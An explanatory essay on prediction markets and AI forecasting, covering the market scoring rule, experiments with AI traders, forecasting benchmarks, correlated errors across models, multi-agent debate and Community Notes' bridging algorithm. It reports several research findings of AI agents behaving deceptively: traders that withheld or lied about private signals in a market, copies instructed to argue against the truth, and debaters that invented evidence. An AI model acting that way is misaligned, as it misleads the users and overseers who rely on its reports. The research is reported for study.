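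Nobody knows how common insider trading is on prediction markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) compares two searches of Polymarket's records for suspicious trading. One flagged accounts in particular markets with combined profits of $143 million. The other identified 1,950 possible insiders among 1.72 million accounts. Both methods look for unusual patterns, which luck or skill can also produce.

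Insider trading is unfair to whoever takes the other side, but it can improve the forecast. Someone who knows that a strike is coming and buys at ten cents raises the price, making it more accurate before the public hears the news. Insider trading harms accuracy later if other people stop trading because they expect to lose to insiders.

*Let the Door Knockers Trade* (Pirate Wires, 2026) argues that campaign workers should be free to bet on their own races. They may know from talking to voters that a campaign is failing, and their trades would put that knowledge into the price. Betting by candidates is more dangerous, because a candidate can lose on purpose. The article reports that Kalshi recently banned three congressional candidates, with fines of up to $6,229.30, and it supports the ban.

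## Can AI models trading with each other find the right answer?

An exchange that has to match buyers with sellers works well for a presidential race, but a small question may attract only a few traders, and a laboratory experiment may have only three. To solve this problem, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, an automated market maker that trades with anyone at prices set by a formula.

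### How the market scoring rule works

In Hanson's logarithmic version, if traders hold Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, each worth $1 if right, the formula is

Cost = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Traders pay whatever their purchase adds to this cost. The price of the next "yes" share is

Price = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The price is 50 cents when nobody holds any shares, and it rises as people buy "yes". Whoever runs the market chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move.

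Suppose b is 100 and a trader wants to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8. The trader must buy 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, "yes" shares. The purchase raises the cost from $69.31 to $160.94, so the trader pays $91.63. If the event happens, the shares pay $138.63, a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $91.63.

Each share costs slightly more than the one before. A trader who puts the chance at 80 percent expects a share to pay 80 cents on average, so it makes sense to keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents. The table shows what happens if this trader stops too early or too late.

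| Price after trading | Profit if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected profit at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $33.65 | $51.08 | $16.70 |
| 0.8 | $47.00 | $91.63 | $19.27 |
| 0.9 | $58.78 | $160.94 | $14.83 |

The same holds for any belief. A trader who believes the chance is p and moves the price from p₀ to r has an expected profit of

b × [p ln(r/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))]

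The slope of this expression is b × [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only when r equals p. Someone who trades once and cares only about profit therefore earns the most by trading honestly. The organiser pays for this incentive, and could lose up to $69.31 in the example.

Someone who will trade again might do better by hiding information at first, or by misleading the others and then profiting from their mistakes. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, the price should still reach the truth if all traders are fully rational.

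### Three traders with part of the answer each

AI models are not fully rational. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested how close they come, using Hanson's rule with b set at 100. Three models took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three signals, such as whether sales in a certain country had been high, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". No trader knew all three signals, but together the traders always had enough information to work out the answer.

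| Level | What each trader knew | Rule for a "yes" answer | Actual signals | Median price on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two signals | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5 |

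At the easy level, the first trader sees a "yes" and should move the price to 0.75. The second trader can infer from that price that the first signal was "yes". Because its own signal is also "yes", it should move the price to 1.

The very hard level requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't change. The first trader sees signals B and C, the second sees A and C, and the third sees A and B. The first trader sees two "yes" signals and can't tell whether the third is also "yes", so the price should go to 0.5. If B and C had both been "no", the first trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0. Everyone can therefore infer that at least one of B and C is "yes".

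The second trader can't tell either, and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been "no", the second trader would have inferred that B was "yes" and, already knowing A, would have known the answer. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that C is "yes". That makes three, so the answer is "no" and the price should fall to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, two of them small open models and the rest from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some teams used three copies of one model and others mixed models. In theory the price should have reached the truth at every difficulty level, but in the typical very hard market it ended up no more informative than a coin toss. People have similar trouble in comparable experiments, where most manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know. The very hard level is a version of a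 well-known logic puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading.

Teams of more capable models did better on average, mainly because they avoided disastrous prices. Their typical market was no more accurate.

### Talking didn't help

One round of honest comments would have been enough to solve even the hardest level. Galanis allowed public comments in about half the markets, but they made no measurable difference to accuracy. Extending trading from three rounds to six or nine, or telling the traders to plan ahead, also made no measurable difference. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of comments and market length. Changing the starting price had no effect on average, though it did affect accuracy at the very hard level.

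At the harder levels, these traders needed to talk to each other, whereas with rational traders the price would reach the truth without discussion. But they often kept their information to themselves. Their private explanations for their trades averaged 83.5 words, while their public comments averaged 40. Galanis had a model judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Withholding and lying were more common at the three harder levels than at the easy one.

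The traders were secretive but not good at strategy. A trader loses nothing by revealing its signal after its last turn, yet the first two traders were hardly more open then. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and comments became franker in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the traders knew their market would last nine. Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the traders first read a summary of the earlier results, including the finding that comments had no effect. These traders were no more accurate, and they withheld and lied more.

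### Stronger models hedged

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the leading models. At the medium level, every market ended within 0.1 of the truth, compared with 69.3 percent in January. At the easy level the share rose from 68.5 to 80.6 percent. The very hard level went differently:

| Final price at the very hard level | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
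|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Confidently wrong | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Hedged, within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Somewhere else | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

The stronger models found the answer no more often than the weaker ones, but they were much less likely to be confidently wrong. A reader is better off with a price of 0.5 than with a confident mistake. The price is still misleading, because a reader could conclude from it that nobody could have known the answer, when the three traders together had all the information. Later models may do better, but a market of AI traders can evidently fail even when all of its information is correct.

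### AI forecasters against the best humans

Galanis gave the traders the facts they needed, but on real questions AI forecasters have to find the facts first, usually with software that searches the news and combines several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms.

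The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions, which weakens the human side of the comparison. Good Judgment objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*, though it competes with the AI systems.

The questions from prediction platforms pose a different problem because forecasters are shown the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. These results therefore don't show how accurate a price would be if AI traders had to set it without people.

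Another risk of testing on past events is that a web search may reveal the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an AI system had matched superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the questions had already resolved. The system's live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids these problems by having AI forecasters, or bots, and ten professional human forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for a team of the ten best bots, where zero would mean that the bots and the professionals did equally well:

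| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The best individual people may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten did so in the spring.

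Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, so a poor bot counts as much as a good one. A market might combine these bots' forecasts better, because traders who keep losing have less money to move the price.

Some AI forecasters already trade for real money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of an AI forecasting company describes turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. One success doesn't show how AI traders do on average, and the founder didn't expect to repeat it, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were starting to compete. But an AI system can research hundreds of markets a week that are too small to be worth a person's time. Unless AI traders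 all make the same mistakes, this could improve prices in markets like Kalshi's House races, which were too small in 2024 to reward careful traders.

### Disputes that never pay out

A market can pay only on an outcome that people can observe, and no such outcome settles a dispute about values. The origin of COVID-19 may never be settled to both sides' satisfaction, so a contract on it might never pay. Other disputes are about cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses the example of whether a Democratic victory would hurt the economy. An exchange could take bets on whether the economy will be weak if the Democrats win, and refund everyone if they lose. But voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already weak. The price of that bet would then be high even if the party had no effect on the economy. Nobody can observe the same year with the other party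 in power, so no exchange can pay out on whether the victory itself hurt the economy.

### Letting models decide who gets paid

Examining the evidence might settle some disputes, and AI systems could do this cheaply. Kalshi's staff now check each outcome against sources named in advance. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone puts up a deposit and proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it. People challenge about 1.5 percent of proposals, and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the challenges.

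*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how well three models could settle 1,189 past Kalshi questions when given the same search results. The best single model agreed with Kalshi's decision on 82.42 percent. A vote weighted by the models' confidence did slightly better, at 83.43 percent. When the models read each other's answers and revised their own, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

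The models did best when all three agreed with high confidence. They were right 97.87 percent of the time in those cases, which made up only 47 percent of the questions. On the rest, the weighted vote must have been right only about 71 percent of the time. Kota recommends sending those questions to people. An exchange could save a lot of work this way, but people would still have to decide the hard cases.

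Kalshi had already accepted an answer to each of Kota's questions. Using models to settle a partisan dispute requires stronger assumptions. The available evidence has to be good enough to decide the matter, and the models must not be biased towards a side or misled by false evidence that traders have planted online. Traders would also be betting on what the models will decide, so if they know the models lean left, the price will reflect that lean as well as the evidence.

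### Paying traders on each other's forecasts

A self-resolving market has no judge and pays traders according to the closing price. Under Hanson's rule, with b again at 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 buys 40.5 shares for $22.31. If the market closes at 0.7, each share pays 70 cents, and the trader makes $6.07. The market closes at a random moment so that traders don't know who will be last, and the last few traders get a fixed fee because nobody trades after them.

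Honest trading can be the best strategy here for the same reason as before. A trader who expects later traders to be honest and better informed can't predict whether the closing price will be above or below its own estimate. That estimate is therefore its best forecast of the closing price, so it earns the most on average by moving the price there.

The argument fails if traders expect the others to be dishonest or to share a mistake. If most of them will repeat their party's line, a trader makes money by repeating it too. Later traders must also work out what earlier ones knew, and Galanis found that AI models often can't. At the very hard level, only about one in six April markets closed near the truth, so a self-resolving market would usually have paid its traders based on the wrong price.

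### Asking the forecaster directly

People could also skip the market and ask an AI forecaster with a good record about matters that nobody can check. For questions of cause and effect, Alexander suggests combining many conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win and the economy was already healthy. This approach assumes that skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

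People would still have to accept the answers. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a goal its author supports. One put it at 1 percent and the other at 2.2 percent. The author decided this was probably not the kind of question the forecasters were good at.

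## Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty, and they gave similar answers. The more often the two systems make the same mistakes, the less the second answer adds to the first.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 60 percent and another gave it 80 percent. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The average of their forecasts, 70 percent, has a squared error of only 0.09. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact rule behind this:

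error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasters − average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast

Each forecast here is 0.1 away from the average, so the gain is 0.01. If both forecasters had said 70 percent, averaging would have gained nothing.

But disagreement is not valuable in itself. Forecasts of 50 and 90 percent are further apart, but they also average 70 percent and leave the same error of 0.09, because the forecasters' average individual error has risen to 0.13. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that changing one part of the rule changes at least one other. A crowd benefits when its members' errors are weakly correlated, so that they are wrong on different questions or in different directions.

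The effective number of forecasters expresses this as a headcount. Suppose N forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The group is then worth this many independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If each forecaster's error has variance v, the average error of N independent forecasters has variance v/N. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which makes it the same as the variance for N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones (10/7.3) when the correlation is 0.70, and to about 2.2 (10/4.6) when it is 0.40.

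| Forecasters | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Adding forecasters can never raise the effective number of independent ones above 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the usual correlation between people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every member shares, such as a common political lean.

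### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Their first set covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, while random choice would give 33 percent. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, while random choice would give 13 percent.

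Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and might mislead people just as easily.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. As rival models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to share the ones that remain. Shared errors also make AI judges less reliable. A model that grades other models' answers tends to accept the wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrates models less accurate than itself.

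Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where small models made rough numerical estimates. About 5.5 percent of the official answers looked doubtful, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5 percent. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

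*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers expected Google's Gemma model to catch errors that Alibaba's Qwen models missed. Instead, the Gemma model's errors were more similar to the larger Qwen model's than the two Qwen models' errors were to each other. The study compared very few models, but it suggests that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models make different mistakes.

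Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote was also less accurate because it gave the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

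### Three forecasters from three companies

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, about 568 forecasting questions that Metaculus had already settled. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Using the average of 0.77, the formula gives the three models together the value of about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three were extremely confident and right on about a quarter of the questions, possibly because the results were in their training data, but leaving those questions out barely changed the correlation.

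Any two forecasters would show some of this correlation, because Spiro's measure of error is the forecast minus the outcome, and both forecasters face the same outcome. Two people who know nothing and always name a number close to 50 percent would both be about 0.5 too low whenever the event happens and about 0.5 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. Averaging can't remove this shared error, so the effective number still reflects how little a second forecast helps. But the correlation exaggerates how similarly the models judge events. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

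Spiro then looked for signs that people were picking up the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Metaculus's human forecasts tended to move towards the numbers the models later gave. The forecasts also moved towards what eventually happened, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so people who rely more on chatbots might be influenced more.

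The models' biases resembled biases people already had. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, the same amount as the models. Across five topics, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but five topics are too few to establish either figure, and the change may be due to chance. The early resemblance is consistent with models learning people's errors from what people write. If they do, someone who checks a mistaken hunch with several chatbots may find that they all share the mistake.

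### Preference training and crowds of copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested how shared errors affect a market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded under Hanson's market scoring rule. They bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer on 67.6 percent of the questions, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy alone. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better.

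Mixing different models reduced the correlation between their errors more than the other practical remedies Begin and colleagues tried. They tested four small models: Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At the lower correlation, ten forecasters are worth about 2.2 independent ones, up from about 1.4. These figures come from models that answered separately, so they don't show how much more accurate a mixed market would be. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly changing accuracy.

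The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, which is fine-tuning on raters' judgments. The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage. The table shows both versions at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| | Error correlation | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
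| 8 billion, before | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| 8 billion, after | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| 70 billion, before | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| 70 billion, after | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |

A second pair of models showed a larger rise in correlation, but the version without preference training barely did better than guessing, so that comparison is less reliable.

All these correlations are between copies of one model. If preference training leads a model to settle on one answer to each question, every copy will repeat that answer, even when it is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that this training makes a crowd of copies less useful. It does not show whether the training also makes rival companies' models more alike, which could happen if their raters reward the same kinds of answers. Developers would still want to use preference training, since the larger model became ten points more accurate with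 it. Even the larger model is small by current standards, and TruthfulQA may exaggerate the correlations because it focuses on misconceptions common in training text.

### A market compared with a discussion

Begin and colleagues also instructed some of the ten Llama copies to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it. They compared the market with group discussion, in which the models read each other's answers and revise their own, with no outside judge.

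| Honest copies out of ten | Market | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

With nine honest copies, discussion beat the market and one copy working alone. With only one honest copy, discussion did worse than guessing, because false arguments spread faster than that copy could correct them. The market held up better against a dishonest majority, because overturning a confident price takes a lot of money. But in every row, the market was less accurate than one honest copy working alone.

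Dishonest traders did much less damage when the researchers programmed them not to bet when the right answer's price was above 65 cents. With one honest copy out of ten, the market's accuracy then rose from 58.4 to 75.2 percent. A trader who wants to make money might behave this way, but someone willing to lose money to mislead the public would keep betting.

### Finding a model that errs differently

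Some newer models from rival companies resemble each other more than others do. Aitchison and colleagues compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, made similar forecasts. Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more.

They then searched for the best team of five forecasts, allowing up to three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was third best alone, but it contributed most to the team because its errors were different from the other models' errors.

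Aitchison and colleagues work for a forecasting company, and they chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score. The differences are also small. Still, the result shows that a slightly less accurate model can be the most useful addition to a group. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. The most accurate models would form the best group if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a more varied group of individually less accurate models can do better.

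Douven had a computer learn from 160 questions with known outcomes how much weight to give each of 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It then combined the models' forecasts on 94 later questions. The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. The weighted forecast had a much better Brier score than a simple average (0.241 versus 0.313, where lower is better), but it was only slightly better than always saying 50 percent. The models had no web search, which probably hurt them. Learning the weights also requires many questions with known answers, so the method offers less help with disputes that nobody can settle.

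### Is it the talking or the second thoughts?

In a group discussion, unlike in a vote, a model that is right might persuade the others to change their answers. Yilun Du and colleagues popularised this method in 2023. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a version in which the models share their answers and reasoning over several rounds, and the majority's final answer counts. Early studies found that discussion made models more accurate on arithmetic and reasoning problems.

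Some of that gain would have come from a vote without any discussion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effects of voting and discussion and finds that majority voting accounts for most of the gain. Begin and colleagues compared discussion with a market and with one copy, but not with a plain vote, so voting may also explain part of their 74.0 percent.

Models may also give better answers just by thinking again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, which disagreed on about a thousand of them. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

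| | Answers changed | Copies correct, disputed questions | Majority vote correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Thinking again alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Seeing others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

The copies changed 37 percent of their answers without seeing anything from each other. Without this control, those changes would have looked like an effect of discussion. The full exchange made individual copies more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57 percent more text. The 37 percent figure is specific to GPT-4o and this set of questions. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

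In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a copy's four companions gave the right answer. The copy ended up right 5.6 percent of the time with no correct companions, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. Copies mostly went along with the larger group. In the ordinary discussions, about half of the copies that had given and kept a wrong answer when alone had no correct companion, and discussion rarely corrects an error that all the models share.

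### When discussion beats a vote

Discussion has outperformed voting or averaging most clearly when the participants were different models of similar ability. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 events, read each other's reasoning and forecast again. When all three had the same background information, discussion reduced their error by about 4 percent. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, although they could also revise their forecasts, so revising alone probably doesn't explain the mixed groups' gain.

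Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with smaller models from the same three companies. In one task, the models estimated the number of discs in a jar. The answer they agreed on after a short chat had a squared error of 0.164 (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. The models improved less when they saw each other's numbers without talking. The gains from talking were similar when the models reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage by an AI system, and forecast football results. Groups made up of copies of one model did not benefit from talking in the tasks where the researchers tested them.

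Mixing models helps less when one is much weaker than the others. Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which was the weakest. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after discussion.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
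| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no other model agreed with them. Telling them to maximise a reward for correct answers didn't stop this. In the group with one of each model, discussion improved on the vote in two subjects, but the group still scored lower than the best single model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.6 percent on general knowledge and 93.2 percent on mathematics.

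The instructions given to the models matter as well. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. They calculated that different models' errors overlapped so little that a perfect judge, who always sided with whichever model was right, would make 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better model alone. They then tried four ways to get some of that gain: a vote, a debate between opposing sides, a discussion aimed at consensus, and a collaborative discussion. In the collaborative discussion, the models quoted evidence that software checked, conceded good points and admitted weaknesses in their own case. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give extra weight to catching every mistake.

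| GPT-4o-mini's partner | Better model alone | Vote | Debate | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

Debate did badly because the debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them. The judge was another copy of GPT-4o-mini and could have done the task alone, unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who had not read the story. In the consensus discussions, a strong model often gave up a correct answer to agree with a weaker partner.

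Collaboration beat a vote whichever of the three partners GPT-4o-mini had, but it beat GPT-4o-mini alone only when the partner was Llama, which was almost as good at the task. When Chen and colleagues repeated that pairing ten times, collaboration beat GPT-4o-mini alone by an average of 2.6 points. With either of the other partners, a user who already knew that GPT-4o-mini was better at this task would have done at least as well using it alone.

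## Do notes approved by people who usually disagree turn out to be accurate?

A group gains most when its members make different mistakes, but models from rival companies often make the same ones. Community Notes, X's annotation system, relies on agreement between people with opposing biases.

### From a written note to public display

X users who join the programme as contributors start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final results. A writer marks a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why in a sentence or two, and usually links to a source. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Contributors had written 3.13 million notes and submitted 235 million ratings by 1 October 2026, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

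The bridging algorithm turns these ratings into a score. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe its main filters. A note needs at least five ratings, a rater must have rated at least ten notes, and the algorithm drops raters whose ratings differ too much from the group's consensus. A note that scores high enough appears under the post, but it may disappear later as new ratings come in.

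### How the algorithm scores a note

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The baseline μ is the general level of ratings across the site. A rater's intercept is high if that person approves of most notes. The factors represent viewpoints, and the predicted rating goes up if the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and down if the signs differ. The note intercept is the approval left over after the formula accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40.

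The algorithm infers the factors from who has agreed with whom, without data on which party anyone supports, but they match politics closely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95.0 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, while 94.6 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other side. The factors also followed the main political divide in the 12 other countries in the study.

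For a simple example, suppose that μ is 0.3, that all rater intercepts are zero, and that the raters form two camps with factors of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates note A as 1, and everyone in the second rates it as 0. The note's intercept and factor must then satisfy two equations:

1 = 0.3 + intercept + factor

0 = 0.3 + intercept − factor

Adding them gives note A an intercept of 0.2, so it stays hidden. Its factor is 0.5, which accounts for the gap between the camps. Note B gets an average rating of 0.8 from each camp because four in five people find it helpful. Its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so X displays it.

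The size of each camp doesn't affect these results. It would have mattered under the system's early rule, which required at least 84 percent of raters to rate a note "helpful." The table shows what happens if 90 percent of the raters belong to the first camp.

| | Intercept | Bridging algorithm | Raters who found it helpful | 84 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.2 | Hidden | 90% | Shown |
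| Note B | 0.5 | Shown | 80% | Hidden |

The real calculation also penalises large values (regularisation), and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. If only the first camp had rated note A, its intercept and factor would have to add up to about 0.7, but any split would fit the ratings equally well. The penalty would make the factor five times as large as the intercept, leaving the intercept at only about 0.1. The note would therefore stay hidden until people from the other camp approved it too.

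### Why agreement might be a sign of accuracy

The formula includes no measure of accuracy. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Jay Baxter argues that people with a long record of disagreement tend to approve the same note only when it is very accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies that support the general idea, in which the ratings of politically balanced groups of ordinary people correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

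A calculation with invented numbers shows how requiring approval from both camps can filter out inaccurate notes. Suppose that half of all proposed notes are accurate. On an uncontroversial subject, each camp approves 80 percent of the accurate notes and 20 percent of the inaccurate ones, and the two camps make their mistakes independently. Both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the accurate notes and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the inaccurate ones. If only notes approved by both camps are displayed, about 94 percent of the displayed notes are accurate.

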